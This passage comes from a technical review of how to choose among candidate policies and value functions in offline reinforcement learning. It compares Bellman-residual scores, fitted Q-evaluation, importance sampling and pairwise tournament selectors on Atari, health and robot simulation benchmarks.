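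Zitovsky and colleagues tested the scores on two small problems, and only the regression-based score worked on both. In a bicycle-balancing task with little randomness, the raw held-out residual chose good policies. Importance sampling failed there, estimating almost every policy's value as zero, because a reward usually arrives only after nearly 100 steps. In a simulated mobile-health trial with noisy transitions and frequent rewards, importance sampling did well and the raw residual did badly.

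They then used logs of four Atari games, with 100 networks to choose from for each log. In the table, 100 means that choosing by a score gave the five best networks, and 0 means that it gave the five worst.

| Score | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual estimated by regression | 95 | 81 | 69 | 65 |
| Raw held-out residual | 87 | 64 | 60 | 47 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 98 | 41 | 53 | 34 |
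| Importance sampling | 66 | 37 | 43 | 24 |

The fitted Q-evaluation figures come from one log per game, and the other figures come from three. The logs were favourable to residuals because they recorded a learner's whole training run and so contained many kinds of play.

The method also needs at least one candidate with a small residual. In a four-state test problem, the poor candidate with the lowest residual gave a policy that earned 0.185, while another poor candidate's policy earned 0.953. The same thing happened on Atari when only shallow networks were available. The method does not handle continuous actions well, and on Atari it took almost a week per log on six high-end graphics processors.

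Zitovsky and colleagues compared four network designs on Seaquest, and those with lower regression error also produced better policies. The best design had an error of 0.065 and a game score of 22,573, against 0.097 and 7,169 for the worst. This suggests that regression error may be useful for choosing a network design even without the full method, though the evidence is limited to four designs on one game.

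### Fitted Q-evaluation as a judge

Another approach scores the policy instead of the Q-function that produced it. The learner runs fitted Q-evaluation on each candidate policy and compares the predicted values at the starting states. Q∗ and 2Q∗ then receive the same score, since they have the same greedy policy.

This was the best score in the tests by Paine and colleagues. Its rank correlation with true value was above 0.9 on most tasks for imitation and for a method that stays close to the recorded actions. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, the correlation was much lower for an algorithm without that restraint. The Q-functions from training were even worse guides there, and made the unrestrained algorithm look best when it was actually worst. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, still chooses its settings by the average value that the learned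 Q-function predicts.

Fitted Q-evaluation requires choosing its own network, learning rate and number of rounds. Zitovsky and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the policies it chose scored 0.24 with one group of settings and 0.88 with another on the bicycle task, and 0 and 0.98 in the health trial. In three of these four cases, it ranked first the candidate trained with the same settings as its own. Paine and colleagues used the same settings for every task and left how to choose them as an open problem.

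Fitted Q-evaluation also takes a lot of computation, because every policy needs its own sequence of regressions. At 20 rounds each, the 96 sepsis policies need 1,920 regressions. Tang and Wiens therefore used importance sampling to discard most candidates and ran fitted Q-evaluation on the rest. Keeping 24 policies cut the number of regressions to a quarter, and the chosen policies were at least as good as those from the full procedure.

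### Comparing candidates in pairs

One can choose settings for fitted Q-evaluation by running it on the same policy π with different settings and selecting among the resulting functions. Jiang and Xie point out that even if there are only two candidates and one is exactly Q^π, none of the standard methods can reliably identify it. The critic needs a function class that contains the Bellman backups of both candidates, and no such class is given.

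BVFT builds a suitable class from the two candidates. It rounds their values to a grid, for example in steps of 5 between 0 and 100, and groups all state-action pairs that have the same two rounded values. This gives at most 400 groups, however many states there are, and both candidates are nearly constant within each group. Averaging targets within groups preserves the contraction, so realisability is enough. Each candidate's score measures how much it changes after a backup followed by this averaging. With more than two candidates, BVFT scores them in pairs and selects the one whose highest score across its pairings is lowest.

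Dropping completeness makes the coverage assumption more complicated. For every pair of candidates, the data must cover what π would do in a simplified process whose states are the groups. The error also shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many records. In *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Jiang (2021) turned BVFT into a procedure with no settings to choose and found it effective on Atari.

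Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replace the groups with a simpler test. Write δ_i for candidate i's temporal-difference error on a record. Its score is

max over j of | average of Q_j(s, a) × δ_i |

so the candidates serve as test functions for one another, and no variance term appears. In the split example, this test ranks the true values first:

| Score per episode | True values (1/2, 1, 0) | Naive minimiser (1/2, 3/4, 1/4) |
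|---|---|---|
| Raw held-out residual | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Pairwise test | 0 | 1/8 |

The error bound for this method, LSTD-Tournament, shrinks as 1/√n, but it becomes useless when two candidates are nearly identical, as functions trained with similar settings often are.

In October 2026, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, proposed using the differences Q_i − Q_j as test functions. If Q_j is the true function, the difference is the value error Δ of candidate i, and the test estimates the average of

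Δ(s, a) × ( Δ(s, a) − γΔ(s', π(s')) )

which usually grows with the squared value error. The method subtracts a penalty for large differences, so that a bad opponent does not spoil a good candidate's score. It requires only averages over held-out records.

For the test to work, this average must not be close to zero when Δ is large. That holds when the data follow the policy's own long-run distribution, but it can fail otherwise. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state process, where the true values are zero and the candidates have the form (w, 2w), the average is w²(5 − 6γ)/2. At γ = 5/6 it is zero for every w, so neither tournament can distinguish the correct function from one that is far too large. A sufficient condition is γ²C < 1, where C is the largest ratio of a pair's frequency one step after the data, following π, to its frequency in the data. Satisfying it at γ = 0.99 requires C below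 about 1.02. Weighting the records to match the policy's visits removes the need for this condition, but the learner must then estimate the weights.

Liu and colleagues tested selectors without training the candidate value functions. They took one policy for a simulated hopping robot and computed its values in 15 versions of the simulator with different gravity or noise. One version served as the real environment, and the selector had to identify that version's values using 3,200 recorded transitions. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable selector, while BVFT mostly behaved like the raw squared error, probably because there were too few transitions to fill its groups. Most selectors got worse as data from a very different policy replaced data from the policy being evaluated.

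van der Laan and colleagues reused these problems and added 220 cases from four simulated robots, each with 60 candidates from fitted Q-evaluation. The table gives the average error in the policy's value. The last column expresses it as a fraction of the range of values among the reference policies.

| Selector | Hopping robot | Hopping robot, poor coverage | Four robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
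| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Raw held-out residual | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

Both tournaments clearly beat the raw residual, but an error of 0.6 of the range is too large to separate good policies from bad ones unless the errors are similar for all policies.

### Which procedure to use

The best-supported way to choose a policy is to train candidates with a method that stays close to the recorded actions, run fitted Q-evaluation on each, and pick the one with the highest predicted value from the starting states. The evidence comes from simulations, and the sepsis result relied on data that covered every treatment. The most promising way to choose the settings of fitted Q-evaluation is a pairwise tournament on held-out records. The evidence for this is less direct, because the recent tests measured errors in a policy's estimated value, not whether the best policy ranked first.

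The regression-based residual has the strongest results when there are few discrete actions, the logged data are varied and enough computing power is available. When the dynamics are almost deterministic, the raw held-out residual is a reasonable substitute that needs less computation. Importance sampling is useful when episodes are short or rewards come early.

None of these scores can check the estimated values of actions missing from the log, because the held-out records lack those actions too. The degree of pessimism is therefore the hardest setting to choose from data, since it is mainly meant to control those values.
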